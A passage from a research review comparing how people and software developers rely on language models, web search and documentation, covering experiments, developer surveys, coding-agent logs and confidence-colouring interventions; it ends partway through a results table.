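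Yazan and colleagues emphasise the warm style's effect on wrong answers, because its effect on right answers narrowly missed statistical significance. But the two effects were almost the same size, with the odds of agreement rising by a factor of about 2.1 for wrong answers and 1.9 for right ones. The warm style seems to have made people more willing to accept answers in general (a lower c, in signal detection terms) rather than worse at telling right from wrong (a lower d′). It had no detectable effect on how often people checked or how accurate they were.

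#### Why AI sources predicted accuracy and web search did not

People who consulted more AI sources, such as another chatbot or an AI summary on a search page, gave more correct answers, but people who opened more ordinary websites did not. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking with another AI tool may be a good strategy, though their results give two reasons to doubt this.

Participants who tended to use AI sources were more accurate than those who didn't, but a given participant was no more accurate on questions where they opened more AI sources than usual. If checking with AI improved accuracy, participants should have done better on those questions, unless they used AI more on the questions they found hardest. People who habitually consult several AI tools may instead be better at judging answers.

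The other reason is that the researchers found a link between using AI sources and higher accuracy only when the experiment's chatbot was right. Consulting another AI tool may therefore have reduced underreliance by reassuring people who were about to reject a right answer, without helping them catch a wrong one. A second model may also make the same mistake as the first, as Churilov found with invented package names.

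Ordinary web search probably didn't help because the chatbot's wrong answers were also common in search results, and participants said they looked for agreement between sources. A participant who had just read the answer "Asian elephants" could, within seconds, find a page that agreed and stop searching. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments by Aslett and others (2024) in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading news as true. So searching instead of asking a model doesn't necessarily protect people from mistakes.

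### Separating the label from the single answer

Li and Aral's participants said they trusted AI answers very slightly less than search results, while every participant whom GPT-3.5 misled in Spatharioti and colleagues' SUV experiment followed its advice. The first result concerns stated trust and the second concerns reliance, so they don't necessarily conflict. The experiments also differed in that Li and Aral gave both groups a single answer and changed the label, whereas Spatharioti and colleagues gave one group an answer and the other a list of pages.

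The simplest way to reconcile these results is that labeling an answer as AI slightly lowers people's stated trust in it, while getting a single complete answer gives them less reason to look further. A developer could believe that AI is less reliable than Google and still stop at a model's answer because it seems to settle the question. A developer given a list of pages has to open at least one and may come across a different answer while looking.

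The evidence for the second half of this explanation is indirect. Search users made more queries and visited more pages, but not necessarily to check what they had found. The experiments by Anderl and colleagues don't settle the matter either, because an encyclopedia page is a single answer, like a chatbot's reply. None of the experiments in this section separated the two effects by giving some people an AI-labelled list of pages and others an unlabelled single answer.

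| Experiment | Equally accurate information for both groups? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues | No, the fifth question was one that the model tended to get wrong | Choices, time, queries and ratings |
| Li and Aral | Yes, the text was identical | Ratings, clicks and time |
| Xu and colleagues | Not controlled | Task scores and stated trust |
| Liang and colleagues | Not controlled, though final performance was similar | Performance, effort and satisfaction |
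| Kaiser and colleagues | Not controlled, though final performance was similar | Choices and websites visited |
| Yazan and colleagues | No group had search alone, but the chatbot was always wrong half the time | Answers, agreement and pages opened |

In the experiments by Liang and Kaiser, participants' final performance was similar across tools, but the tools may still have differed in accuracy. Participants may have corrected a worse tool's errors or missed a better tool's few errors.

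None of these experiments answers the central question of whether people accept more wrong answers from a model than from search results that are wrong just as often. Li and Aral came closest on accuracy, but most of their questions were policy debates with no agreed answer, and nobody had to act on what they read. Yazan and colleagues came closest on behaviour, but they had no group with only a search engine, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbot made people check less.

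### From shoppers and quiz-takers to developers

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, answering questions that had little to do with their work. Developers know more about their subject, but this may not protect them much from accepting wrong answers. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong.

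Knowledge about AI seems more useful. The researchers asked participants how well they understood terms such as "hallucination", "token" and "retrieval-augmented generation". Those who reported a better understanding were better at finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, although they didn't check more often. Most developers would presumably rate their understanding highly. But they may also resemble the technology workers in Li and Aral's experiment, who trusted AI answers more than other people did, so it's hard to say which tendency would be stronger.

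Developers should also benefit more from checking than the quiz-takers did. They can usually find what a default is meant to be in the official documentation for the right version, whereas no single website is authoritative on which animal first recognised itself in a mirror.

Comparisons between language models and search engines are becoming less clear because search pages often start with a model's answer. Li and Aral ran more than 11,000 real queries through Google in late 2024, and 49% of those phrased as questions returned an AI answer. A developer who says they "looked it up on Google" may therefore have read only the AI answer.

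The SUV experiment is most relevant to errors that cause no visible failure, such as a wrong timeout or an insecure default. Its participants didn't have to fit the packages into a vehicle, so the 27 who chose the wrong one had a plausible number and nothing to contradict it.

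## Experiments with programmers

Programmers missed many of the models' mistakes, even though they can run the code and look up anything that seems odd, which might make mistakes easier for them to catch than for shoppers and quiz-takers. It's harder to say whether they would have missed fewer with search results, because researchers have compared models with different alternatives, including human-written answers, web search and a more limited chatbot.

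### ChatGPT and Stack Overflow

On Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, gave 517 of these questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and compared its replies with the accepted answers. They found incorrect information in 52% of the replies and judged 77% verbose. ChatGPT made fewer errors on popular questions and on those posted before its release, presumably because more of its training text covered them.

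Twelve programmers rated 56 pairs of answers, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from a person. They preferred ChatGPT's answer about 35% of the time and overlooked the misinformation in its wrong answers 39% of the time.

Conditions were good for catching errors, since the researchers asked participants to judge correctness and participants had a second answer for comparison. All 12 participants tested some of the code, and 7 searched for unfamiliar terms and read documentation. A programmer in a hurry would probably have missed more errors. But with so few ratings, the 39% could easily be off by more than 10 percentage points in either direction.

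Kabir and colleagues asked participants who had missed an error why they missed it. Seven mentioned ChatGPT's logical, thorough and easy-to-read explanations, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise. People can be wrong about their own reasons, but the first reason fits the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that longer explanations raise confidence without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Kabir and colleagues also observed that participants often missed errors when checking required running the code or reading long documentation.

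Participants rated the Stack Overflow answers 4.41 for correctness on average and ChatGPT's 3.21, so they didn't trust ChatGPT more overall and had noticed which source was better. The study also gives no matching figure for errors that people missed in Stack Overflow answers.

A separate team, Kabir, Hassan and colleagues (2023), found the opposite preference in *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance*. Thirty Java developers each compared ten pairs of answers without knowing the sources, and they preferred ChatGPT's in 203 of 300 ratings. Both teams used GPT-3.5, so a better model doesn't explain the difference, but the choice of questions might. The second team used Stack Overflow discussions that programmers had cited in their Java code, and these were probably more popular than average. The researchers judged ChatGPT's answer to be better for 97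 of the 130 questions in their full set, so the developers may have preferred its answers because they were better.

These error rates are out of date. At a 52% error rate, a programmer who missed 39% of the errors would accept about 20 wrong answers in 100 questions. With a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the same programmer would accept about 2. However, the share of errors that people miss could well have risen, since the remaining mistakes may be subtler and programmers who rarely see mistakes have less reason to check for them.

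### Models against web search

GILT is an experimental assistant that sits inside a code editor and answers questions about the code on the screen. In 2024 its developers reported a test comparing it with ordinary search engines. The 32 participants, half of them students, used both tools on different tasks and had 20 minutes for each. The tasks were small changes to working programs that used either Bokeh, a library for drawing charts, or Open3D, a library for 3D graphics. In one, participants had to make a 3D rabbit sit upright on a chair.

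Participants completed significantly more of the work with GILT than with a search engine, but their speed and their scores on a quiz about the code did not differ significantly. They also rated GILT more useful and easier to use. Some changed the code without reading all of it, and one was surprised by how little of it they had needed to know.

In these tasks, not reading the code was fairly safe, because anyone could see whether the rabbit was upright. An error such as a wrong default timeout wouldn't be visible in the same way. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can help people use an unfamiliar library, but it provides little evidence about whether they would notice a wrong answer that isn't visible on the screen.

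Language models also did well in two other comparisons with web search. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Weber and colleagues in which 24 people completed Python tasks with GitHub Copilot (which suggests code as people type), a GPT-3 chatbot, or web search. With either AI tool, they met more requirements per minute and reported being more satisfied than with web search. In *Understanding Help-Seeking Behavior of Students Using LLMs vs. Web Search* (2024), students wrote database queries with an ordinary language model, one that an instructor had adapted, or web search. Students seemed more engaged with the adapted model, and the quality of their work did not fall.

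### Security and confidence

Insecure code usually works, so a programmer can test it and still miss the problem. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, programming tasks with security risks. All the participants could use a web browser, and 33 also had an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code.

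| Task | Secure answers, browser and AI | Secure answers, browser only |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one directory only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

The people with the assistant were on average more confident on every task that their code was secure, but on the first four tasks they were less often right.

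The message-signing task shows how documentation could have helped. The assistant often used libraries whose documentation warned that they were insecure. One participant got code from the assistant that didn't run, worked out from the error message which library was missing, wrote some tests and submitted the answer once it passed. The tests confirmed that the signature worked, but the security warning was in the documentation, which the participant had no obvious reason to open.

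In the file task, the assistant's code typically checked that a path began with the permitted directory's name but didn't first convert the path to its standard form, so a path containing ".." could lead outside the directory. People who avoided this mistake tended to be those who already knew about it or learned of it while searching the web. Perry and colleagues suggest that people with an assistant may have searched less. That would fit a later survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), in which developers reported searching documentation and forums less when they program with AI.

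The statistical evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because only 14 people had no assistant. After adjusting for security training, student status and years of programming, Perry and colleagues estimated that the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer across all the tasks (p = 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance). With the same adjustments and a correction for multiple tests, the effect wasn't significant on any single task. Simpler comparisons showed significant differences in particular mistakes. For example, 36% of the people with the assistant wrote database code that an attacker could exploit by typing commands into a form, compared with 7% of those without it.

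Other studies found weaker evidence of harm. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that Sandoval and colleagues found only 10% more security bugs among people who wrote C code with an AI assistant than among people who wrote it without one. The C task was also the only one in Perry and colleagues' study where the assistant did no clear harm. In *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2026), Mohamed, Assi and Guizani reviewed 39 studies published up to the end of 2024 and found contradictory evidence on whether assistants improve or worsen code quality.

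Perry and colleagues also found that people who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant more. In the file task, their average trust rating was 4.0, compared with 1.5 for people who wrote secure code. But only about four people with the assistant solved that task securely. They may also have trusted the assistant less because they found problems in its code, in which case their distrust was as much a result of careful checking as a cause of it.

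Of the experiments with programmers, this one comes closest to showing that people overtrust models relative to search. Both groups could search the web, and the group that also had a model was more confident and apparently less often right. But the experiment can't show that people trust a model more than equally bad search results, because the model may have given worse advice than the websites. Another limitation is that the confidence ratings were for finished code, which most participants had partly written themselves.

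### Learning an unfamiliar library

A programmer who looks up facts in documentation may learn things that make later mistakes easier to spot. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when they use an assistant. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Everyone had web search and written instructions that explained the necessary parts of Trio. Half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full, correct solution. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could, then gave them a quiz without AI.

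The group with the assistant finished in about 23 minutes on average, compared with 25 for the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The assistant group scored significantly lower on the quiz. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, gives the averages as 50% with the assistant and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code.

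A likely reason is that people without the assistant got more practice dealing with errors. The typical person without it ran into three errors while programming, compared with one for the typical person with it. Some of those errors, such as forgetting to wait for an operation to finish, forced people to understand how Trio works.

Results varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the group into six patterns of use.

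| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
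| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts used the assistant much as others might use documentation, and they scored about as well as the people who had no assistant. This suggests that developers can ask a model to explain a library without learning much less about it, but may learn less if they ask it to do the work. But the groups were very small, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers.

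The assistant could solve both tasks correctly, so participants weren't wrong to rely on it. The experiment measured a possible later harm, since people who learn less about a library have less knowledge to draw on when a model gets something wrong. The quiz came immediately after the tasks, so it's unclear how long the difference would last.

Coding agents could make this problem worse because they leave people with less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variation on tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, while the comparison group used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, like a reference page. The agent group built more accurate games but did much worse on questions about their own code. When both groups then had to extend their games using only the chatbot, the agent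 group did little better than the comparison group, despite starting from better code. Students who pasted in the task description or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), researchers planted changes in programs and asked participants to find them. Participants found 88.5% of the changes in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with a language model, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. Because they knew there were changes to find, and were familiar with the original code in the first two cases, the 80% figure is not an estimate of how often programmers catch a model's own mistakes.

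People often seem to know that they understand less when they use a model. Students in Balepur and colleagues' study reported weaker understanding with the agent but preferred it because it was quick and easy. Some of Shen and Tamkin's participants said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. These people were trading understanding for convenience more than overestimating the model. Participants in Perry and colleagues' experiment were in a worse position because insecure code gave them no sign that anything was missing.

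### Whether expertise protects

Expertise may help programmers notice a model's mistakes, either because they are better at judging code in general or because they already know the particular fact that the model gets wrong. The evidence for the second explanation is stronger.

In Perry and colleagues' experiment, people who had never taken a security class had about half the odds of writing a secure answer, an effect about as large as that of having the assistant. This estimate covers people with and without the assistant, so it shows that training helped overall, but not that it gave extra protection to people using the assistant. People without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs in the database task and 22% in the encryption task, compared with 7% and 9% for people with experience. The two groups' copying rates barely differed in the other three tasks.

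Similarly, in the GILT experiment, people with experience of charts or 3D graphics scored higher on the quiz about the code, but general programming experience had no significant effect. Professionals, most of whom were researchers, completed significantly more work with GILT than with search, while students didn't. One likely reason is that professionals used the library's own terms in their questions. In one chart task, several professionals but no students used the key term "annular wedge", which appeared several times in the code.

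General programming experience seems to offer less protection. Shen and Tamkin found that participants who used the assistant scored lower on the quiz, on average, at every level of experience. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half of them reported at least seven years of coding. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, skill in Java had no significant effect on the search for planted changes. Balepur and colleagues found that students with stronger web skills understood their code better with either tool. But among students who had used the agent, those with stronger skills were no better at extending their code afterwards.

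In the Stack Overflow study, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues found no significant relationship between topic expertise and missed errors. With 12 participants, only a very strong relationship would have shown up, so this is weak evidence that expertise doesn't help people notice errors.

Professionals may also be more careful at work than in a laboratory. In *Beyond Code Generation*, Khojah, Mohamad and colleagues (2024) followed 24 software engineers who used ChatGPT in their jobs for a week, with no comparison group. Some didn't trust the answers and checked them thoroughly, and participants saw the lack of sources as a particular problem.

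None of these experiments compared how many wrong answers the same programmers accepted with a familiar library and with an unfamiliar one. Shen and Tamkin's study and the GILT study deliberately used unfamiliar libraries. Still, people seem to accept an assistant's answers more readily when they know less about the subject. One participant in Perry and colleagues' study, who was weak in JavaScript, trusted the assistant to be better at it. That was reasonable, since the assistant probably was better. But programmers who are weak in a language are also the least able to tell when the assistant is wrong, and someone with ten years of experience in another language can't tell from that experience whether an unfamiliar database requires a password by default.

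### The missing comparison

None of these experiments gave programmers a model and a search engine that were equally accurate, and none compared a model with official documentation alone.

| Experiment | What the comparison used | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues | Accepted Stack Overflow answers | Preferences, ratings and missed errors in ChatGPT's answers |
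| Kabir, Hassan and colleagues | Accepted or most popular Stack Overflow answers | Preferences and ratings |
| GILT | Search engines | Work completed, time and understanding |
| Perry and colleagues | A web browser | Security of the code and confidence in it |
| Shen and Tamkin | Web search and written instructions | Time and understanding |
| Balepur and colleagues | A chatbot limited to short, generic examples | Quality of the code and understanding |

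Only the first experiment in the table directly counted how many of the model's wrong answers programmers missed, and it did not do the same for the human answers. If the programmers had also missed 39% of the errors on Stack Overflow, the result would be evidence that they are bad at spotting errors in general, and would have little to do with AI.

One practical difficulty is stopping programmers from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings. Balepur and colleagues gave their comparison group a limited chatbot partly to avoid this problem. An experiment on search would also have to remove the AI answers that appear above many search results.

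## What surveys and usage records show about developers

Most of the experiments with programmers had a few dozen participants. Surveys cover the ordinary work of thousands of developers, but they rely on self-reports. Developers say they use AI alongside search engines and documentation, and trust it mainly when they can check its answers. There is much less evidence about how often they check them.

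### Where developers look for answers

Stack Overflow has surveyed programmers every year since 2011. Its 2026 survey drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries (Stack Overflow, 2026). Of the 16,664 people who answered a question about where they look for answers, 83% said they search online and 70% said they ask an AI (Stack Overflow, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!*, 2026). These shares add up to 153%, so at least 53% of those who answered do both.

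The 83% figure may overstate how many developers still read web pages, since some may read only the AI answer above the search results. For specific answers, respondents mentioned colleagues (72%), the code (63%) and documentation (60%). None of these percentages measures how often developers use each source. A developer who asks a model forty times a day and opens the documentation once a month counts once under each.

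In February 2026, Stack Overflow polled almost 900 of its users about which source they use first when learning a new language or solving a particular problem. According to the company's *Domain expertise still wanted*, experienced developers started with technical documentation 30% of the time and with AI 29% of the time. The two are effectively tied, because the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points even if all 900 people were experienced developers. Early-career developers started with AI 36% of the time, and mid-career developers 39%.

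Only 1% of developers used AI alone, while 58% used both AI and technical documentation, and half used both AI and Stack Overflow. Stack Overflow's interpretation, that developers use the other sources to validate what AI tells them, doesn't follow from this overlap. The figures appear to cover the previous three years, so a developer who read one official guide in 2024 and has asked a model everything since would still count as using both AI and documentation. Developers may also use the sources for different things, such as documentation to learn how a library works and a model to explain an error message.

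Stack Overflow ran this poll and designed it with OpenAI, and both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. OpenAI sells models, and Stack Overflow licenses its archive to AI developers as "verified" technical knowledge and sells companies a system for managing their own knowledge. The poll's main message, that developers increasingly use AI but still need knowledge from people, suits both companies, which is a reason to be more suspicious of the interpretation than of the percentages.

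In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visit the site less for simple questions, while 16% said they visit more to check the source of an AI answer. Official documentation sites may be losing readers in the same way, which would hurt software makers who use those pages to advertise paid products. A fall in visits would be weak evidence that developers trust AI too much, because a tool that retrieves the right page and reports it accurately gives them the official answer without a visit. Automated visits could also hide a fall in human readers, so a site would have to count the two separately.

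### Two figures for trust in 2025

In 2025, Stack Overflow asked developers how much they trusted the accuracy of AI tools' output. Stack Overflow (2025) reports that 33% trusted it (3.1% highly and 29.6% somewhat) and 46% distrusted it. But Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) puts trust at 29%, down from 40% in previous years. Both the 33% and 29% figures have spread, and ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) includes both.

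Stack Overflow did not explain how it calculated the 29%. It may have counted only the 29.6% who "somewhat" trusted AI and dropped the decimal. If so, and if the earlier 40% included people who highly trusted AI, the comparison makes the fall look slightly larger than it was. The 33% is the safer figure for 2025 because readers can calculate it from the published answers.

How far trust fell is also somewhat uncertain. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) says that the 2025 survey introduced a neutral option, which could have attracted people who would otherwise have chosen "somewhat trust". (This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 results, in which 40% trusted AI and 31% distrusted it, apparently leaving 29% who did neither.) But a new neutral option should also have lowered distrust, which instead rose from 31% to 46%, according to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer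 Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). The 2025 respondents were therefore probably more distrustful than the 2024 respondents.

However, the mix of developers who responded may have changed between surveys. In 2025, 56% of respondents in India trusted AI tools, compared with 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany. If India's share of responses rose by 10 percentage points and Germany's fell by the same amount, overall trust would increase by 3.4 percentage points even if trust within each country stayed the same.

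The Solidity project, which maintains a programming language used mainly for blockchain programs, found similar distrust in its 2025 survey of 1,095 developers. Of these, 88% used AI tools at least monthly and 45% expressed distrust in the output, so at least 33% used tools they distrusted. This is compatible with well-calibrated trust, since a tool that is often wrong can still save time if its user expects mistakes and catches them.

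### Why trust did not rise from 31% to 87%

Stack Overflow announced in 2026 that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". But it had changed the question from one about accuracy to one about how much people trusted the output as part of their workflow, and the answers described when they trusted it. The percentages below come from 14,304 people.

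| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% is the sum of every answer that begins with "I trust it". A developer who expects frequent mistakes from AI and tests everything it writes might have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025, but would naturally choose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026. Stack Overflow would then count the same opinion as distrust in the first survey and trust in the second.

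Comparing the 33% who trusted AI's accuracy in 2025 with the 6.6% who trusted AI for important decisions in 2026 would be just as misleading, because it would suggest that trust had collapsed. The 2025 question didn't mention important decisions, and many people who somewhat trusted AI's accuracy presumably wouldn't have let it make one.

The starting figure of 31% is also puzzling, because it matches neither of the overall figures Stack Overflow published for 2025. It matches the share of experienced developers who trusted AI that year (2.5% highly and 28.6% somewhat). It is also the share of all respondents who *distrusted* AI in 2024, which may be a coincidence.

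In both years, Stack Overflow also asked how favourable people were towards using AI tools in their work, and this question itself changed much less than the one about trust. The favourable share rose from 59.7% to 62.0%, and the unfavourable share from 20.4% to 21.5%. If trust had nearly tripled, attitudes would probably have improved more than this, although people can like a tool for its speed without believing everything it produces.

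The group of respondents also changed. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow stopped asking people whether they were developers by profession in its 2026 survey and reworded its question about using AI. Far fewer people answered the trust question in 2026 than in 2025, when 33,244 did.

The two questions are too different to measure how developers' trust in AI has changed since 2025. Trust may well have risen, because the tools have improved greatly.

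### What developers count as checking

Nearly half of the 2026 respondents said they trust AI when they can easily verify its output. Whether this protects them depends on what they count as verification. A developer who runs a program and sees it work may feel that they have checked the model's answer, but a successful test can miss a security problem, as it did for one participant in Perry and colleagues' experiment.

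In *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) analysed interviews with 13 interns and junior developers at companies in Brazil. The participants said AI had become the first place they looked, ahead of documentation, forums and colleagues. One said, "I practically don't look at documentation anymore", except for something extremely specific. Another found it much more convenient to ask AI a question than to read documentation and work out where the mistake was.

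According to Bastos and Ribeiro, participants' decisions about whether to use AI depended most on whether they could check the result, and less on deadlines or the difficulty of the task. One participant used AI only for things they already knew how to do, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether the answer was right. Another wouldn't trust AI to configure Terraform, a tool for setting up servers and other infrastructure, without knowing how Terraform worked. A developer who asked a model only about software they knew would rarely accept a wrong default from it.

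But the participants' examples suggest that they were less strict than this. Among other things, they used AI to work with external libraries that they thought weren't worth studying. Someone who hasn't studied a library can run the code, but has little other basis for judging what a model says about it. One participant used AI to connect a program to Google Maps without understanding how to do it, asked a colleague to review the code, and still felt uneasy. Another let AI write a business rule for a financial project without knowing the rule. The client noticed a mistake, and the team had to reverse operations.

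Bastos and Ribeiro treat the last two cases as examples of what happens when people ignore the rule. They also argue that newcomers are more cautious than earlier research suggested, because mistakes cause them more trouble. The interviews can't establish this, since people may describe a rule they wish they followed. The participants seem to have misjudged some of their own habits. Nearly all said that AI makes people dependent, but nearly all denied that they had become dependent themselves. Participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment also seem to have overestimated how selectively they checked.

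The sample was also small, and Bastos and Ribeiro recruited it through personal contacts and LinkedIn. The study is useful for learning how junior developers think about checking, but not for estimating how many have stopped reading documentation.

There is a similar gap between what people say about sources and what they do with them. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 93% of respondents said it was at least somewhat important for AI to cite its sources, and 52% said very important. Yet Yazan and colleagues' participants, who weren't developers, hardly ever followed the chatbot's links. People may value a link mostly because it suggests the answer can be checked. That would be risky, because Seo and colleagues found that links often lead to pages that don't support the answer.

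### Trust in models compared with search engines

None of the trust questions above asked developers about search engines, so the results can't show whether developers trust models more than search. Enock and Margetts (2026) compared the British public's trust in the two in *Large Language Models in the UK*. They surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 about their trust in six sources of information. Each person rated the sources on two of six topics.

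Between 63% and 71% of people trusted models at least somewhat for information about elections, public services, climate change, legal matters and health. For personal relationships, 38% did. On all six topics, people trusted models less than online search and experts, but more than social media or newspapers and television.

This agrees with Li and Aral's experiment, in which people rated an answer very slightly lower if it had an AI label. It is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the overtrust theory, in which people ask models because they believe them more than any other source. Enock and Margetts suggest instead that people may choose a less trusted source over a better one because it is easier to reach and they trust it enough.

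The survey didn't cover software, and developers may differ from the public. People who used models at least weekly had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting them, depending on the topic, compared with less frequent users. Most developers are heavy users. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day, so developers might be more trusting than the public. But they also see more of AI's mistakes. In 2025, 66% of developers told Stack Overflow they had been frustrated by AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite".

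Enock and Margetts called their search category "Google / Other search", so some people's trust in "search" may have included trust in the AI answers on Google's pages.

### Why a survey can't measure calibration

Stack Overflow's surveys can't show whether developers trust AI too much, because they don't record how often each person's tools are right. Suppose two developers both say they "somewhat trust" AI, but one uses a model that retrieves the official documentation and is right 98% of the time, while the other uses an old free model that is right 70% of the time. The first may trust the tool too little and the second too much.

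Levels of trust are also hard to interpret because models' accuracy changes over time. If models improve while trust stays the same, developers who were overconfident in them can become well calibrated. A fall in trust could mean that developers have become either more realistic or unfairly suspicious.

The surveys also have a self-selection problem, because Stack Overflow recruited people mainly through its own website, newsletters and blog. Stack Overflow (2025) acknowledges that its most engaged users were more likely to notice the invitations. Developers who now ask a model everything and no longer visit the site were presumably less likely to see them, so the surveys may miss some of the people who rely on AI most.

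Suppose, as an invented example, that half of developers visit Stack Overflow often and 33% of them trust AI, while the other half rarely visit and 60% of them trust it. Trust among all developers would be 46.5%, but a survey that reached only the frequent visitors would report 33%. A larger sample of frequent visitors wouldn't correct the error. A survey could also understate trust if developers with strong complaints about AI are especially keen to take part.

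### What coding agents read

Records of what people do during ordinary work could avoid these problems with self-reports, but the most detailed ones on documentation cover coding agents rather than the developers who use them. Agents are becoming an important part of how developers get information. In Stack Overflow's surveys, the share of developers using agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in a smaller poll in April 2026.

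Gao and Chen found that agents searched for, read or wrote a documentation file at least once in 316 of the 557 sessions they studied.

| Type of file | Share of 3,033 interactions |
|---|---|
| Instructions written for agents | 35.4% |
| Agents' own working notes | 25.1% |
| Task descriptions and requirements | 9.9% |
| Configuration | 6.8% |
| Project introductions (README files) | 6.5% |
| References for programming interfaces | 1.3% |
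| Troubleshooting guides | 0.4% |
| Everything else | 14.6% |

Instructions for agents tell them how to work on a particular project, such as which commands to run. Working notes are mostly plans and logs that agents write for themselves. Together these two types made up 60.5% of interactions, or about 55% after Gao and Chen corrected for deliberately including more sessions with the rarer agents.

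These figures cover both reading and writing. When Gao and Chen counted only agents' searching and reading, the two types made up 57.4%, or about half after the correction, and interface references still made up only 2.3%.

The study doesn't show that agents ignore official documentation, because Gao and Chen could mainly see files inside the project, not web pages. They also couldn't see explanations inside code files or what the model remembered from its training. An agent that looked up `server.timeout` on the Node.js website and one that guessed the default would therefore look the same in their data.

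Gao and Chen found no case in which an agent explicitly checked code against documentation. Agents ran a test within three steps of consulting documentation only 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% at other moments. The odds were still about 60% lower after adjustment for the stage of the work, session length and type of agent. A harmless explanation is that agents often read several documents in a row and reason about them before testing. Agents may also compare their code with the documentation in their reasoning, which the researchers couldn't see.

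Agents rarely turned to documentation first when something went wrong. After 2,034 failures, such as a failed test or a tool error, agents next read code in 31.0% of cases, retried the same action in 19.9%, and read documentation in 5.4%. Reading code isn't necessarily worse, since an installed library's code shows what that version does.

The records are also limited because developers chose which sessions to share, and 87% of the full collection came from one family of agents. A language model sorted the files that were hard to classify, including most of the working notes, and nobody checked its labels by hand. The 25.1% figure is therefore less certain than the general finding that agents write and reread many notes of their own.

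The logs also can't show whether developers relied too much on the agents, because Gao and Chen didn't record whether the agents' claims about the software were right or how confident developers were in those claims. An agent that never opens the documentation but is right 99% of the time may deserve more trust than one that reads every page and is right 90% of the time. Developers may have wrongly assumed that an agent had read the documentation, but the logs don't record what they assumed.

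Gao and Chen analysed a second set of records, covering 33,097 changes that agents had proposed to public software projects, and found that 41.5% altered documentation. When an agent changed code and documentation at separate times, it changed the code first in 82.5% of cases. Maintainers accepted 81% of the proposals that altered documentation, not counting those still under consideration.

A developer who checks a model's answer against the documentation may be reading text that a model also wrote. Liu and colleagues found that agents often get details wrong when they write documentation. If maintainers miss some of those mistakes, a developer could ask a model for a default value, find the same value in the project's documentation, and reasonably but wrongly conclude that two independent sources agree.

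## Experiments with sources, warnings and confidence markers

A tool could help developers see which of a model's answers need checking by colouring the doubtful parts, linking to sources or making people think before they see the answer. Researchers have tested all three. Some changes affected how much people said they trusted an answer but not what they did with it, and others did the reverse. Only a few helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

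### Colouring doubtful numbers

The clearest success comes from a second experiment on delivery vehicles by Spatharioti and colleagues. All 120 participants used a language model to make three choices between SUVs. One group saw plain answers, a second saw measurements in red if the model's confidence in them was low, and a third also saw all the other measurements in green. On the third choice, the model's first answer often contained a wrong measurement, which the second and third groups saw in red.

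| Third choice | No colours | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Average queries | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

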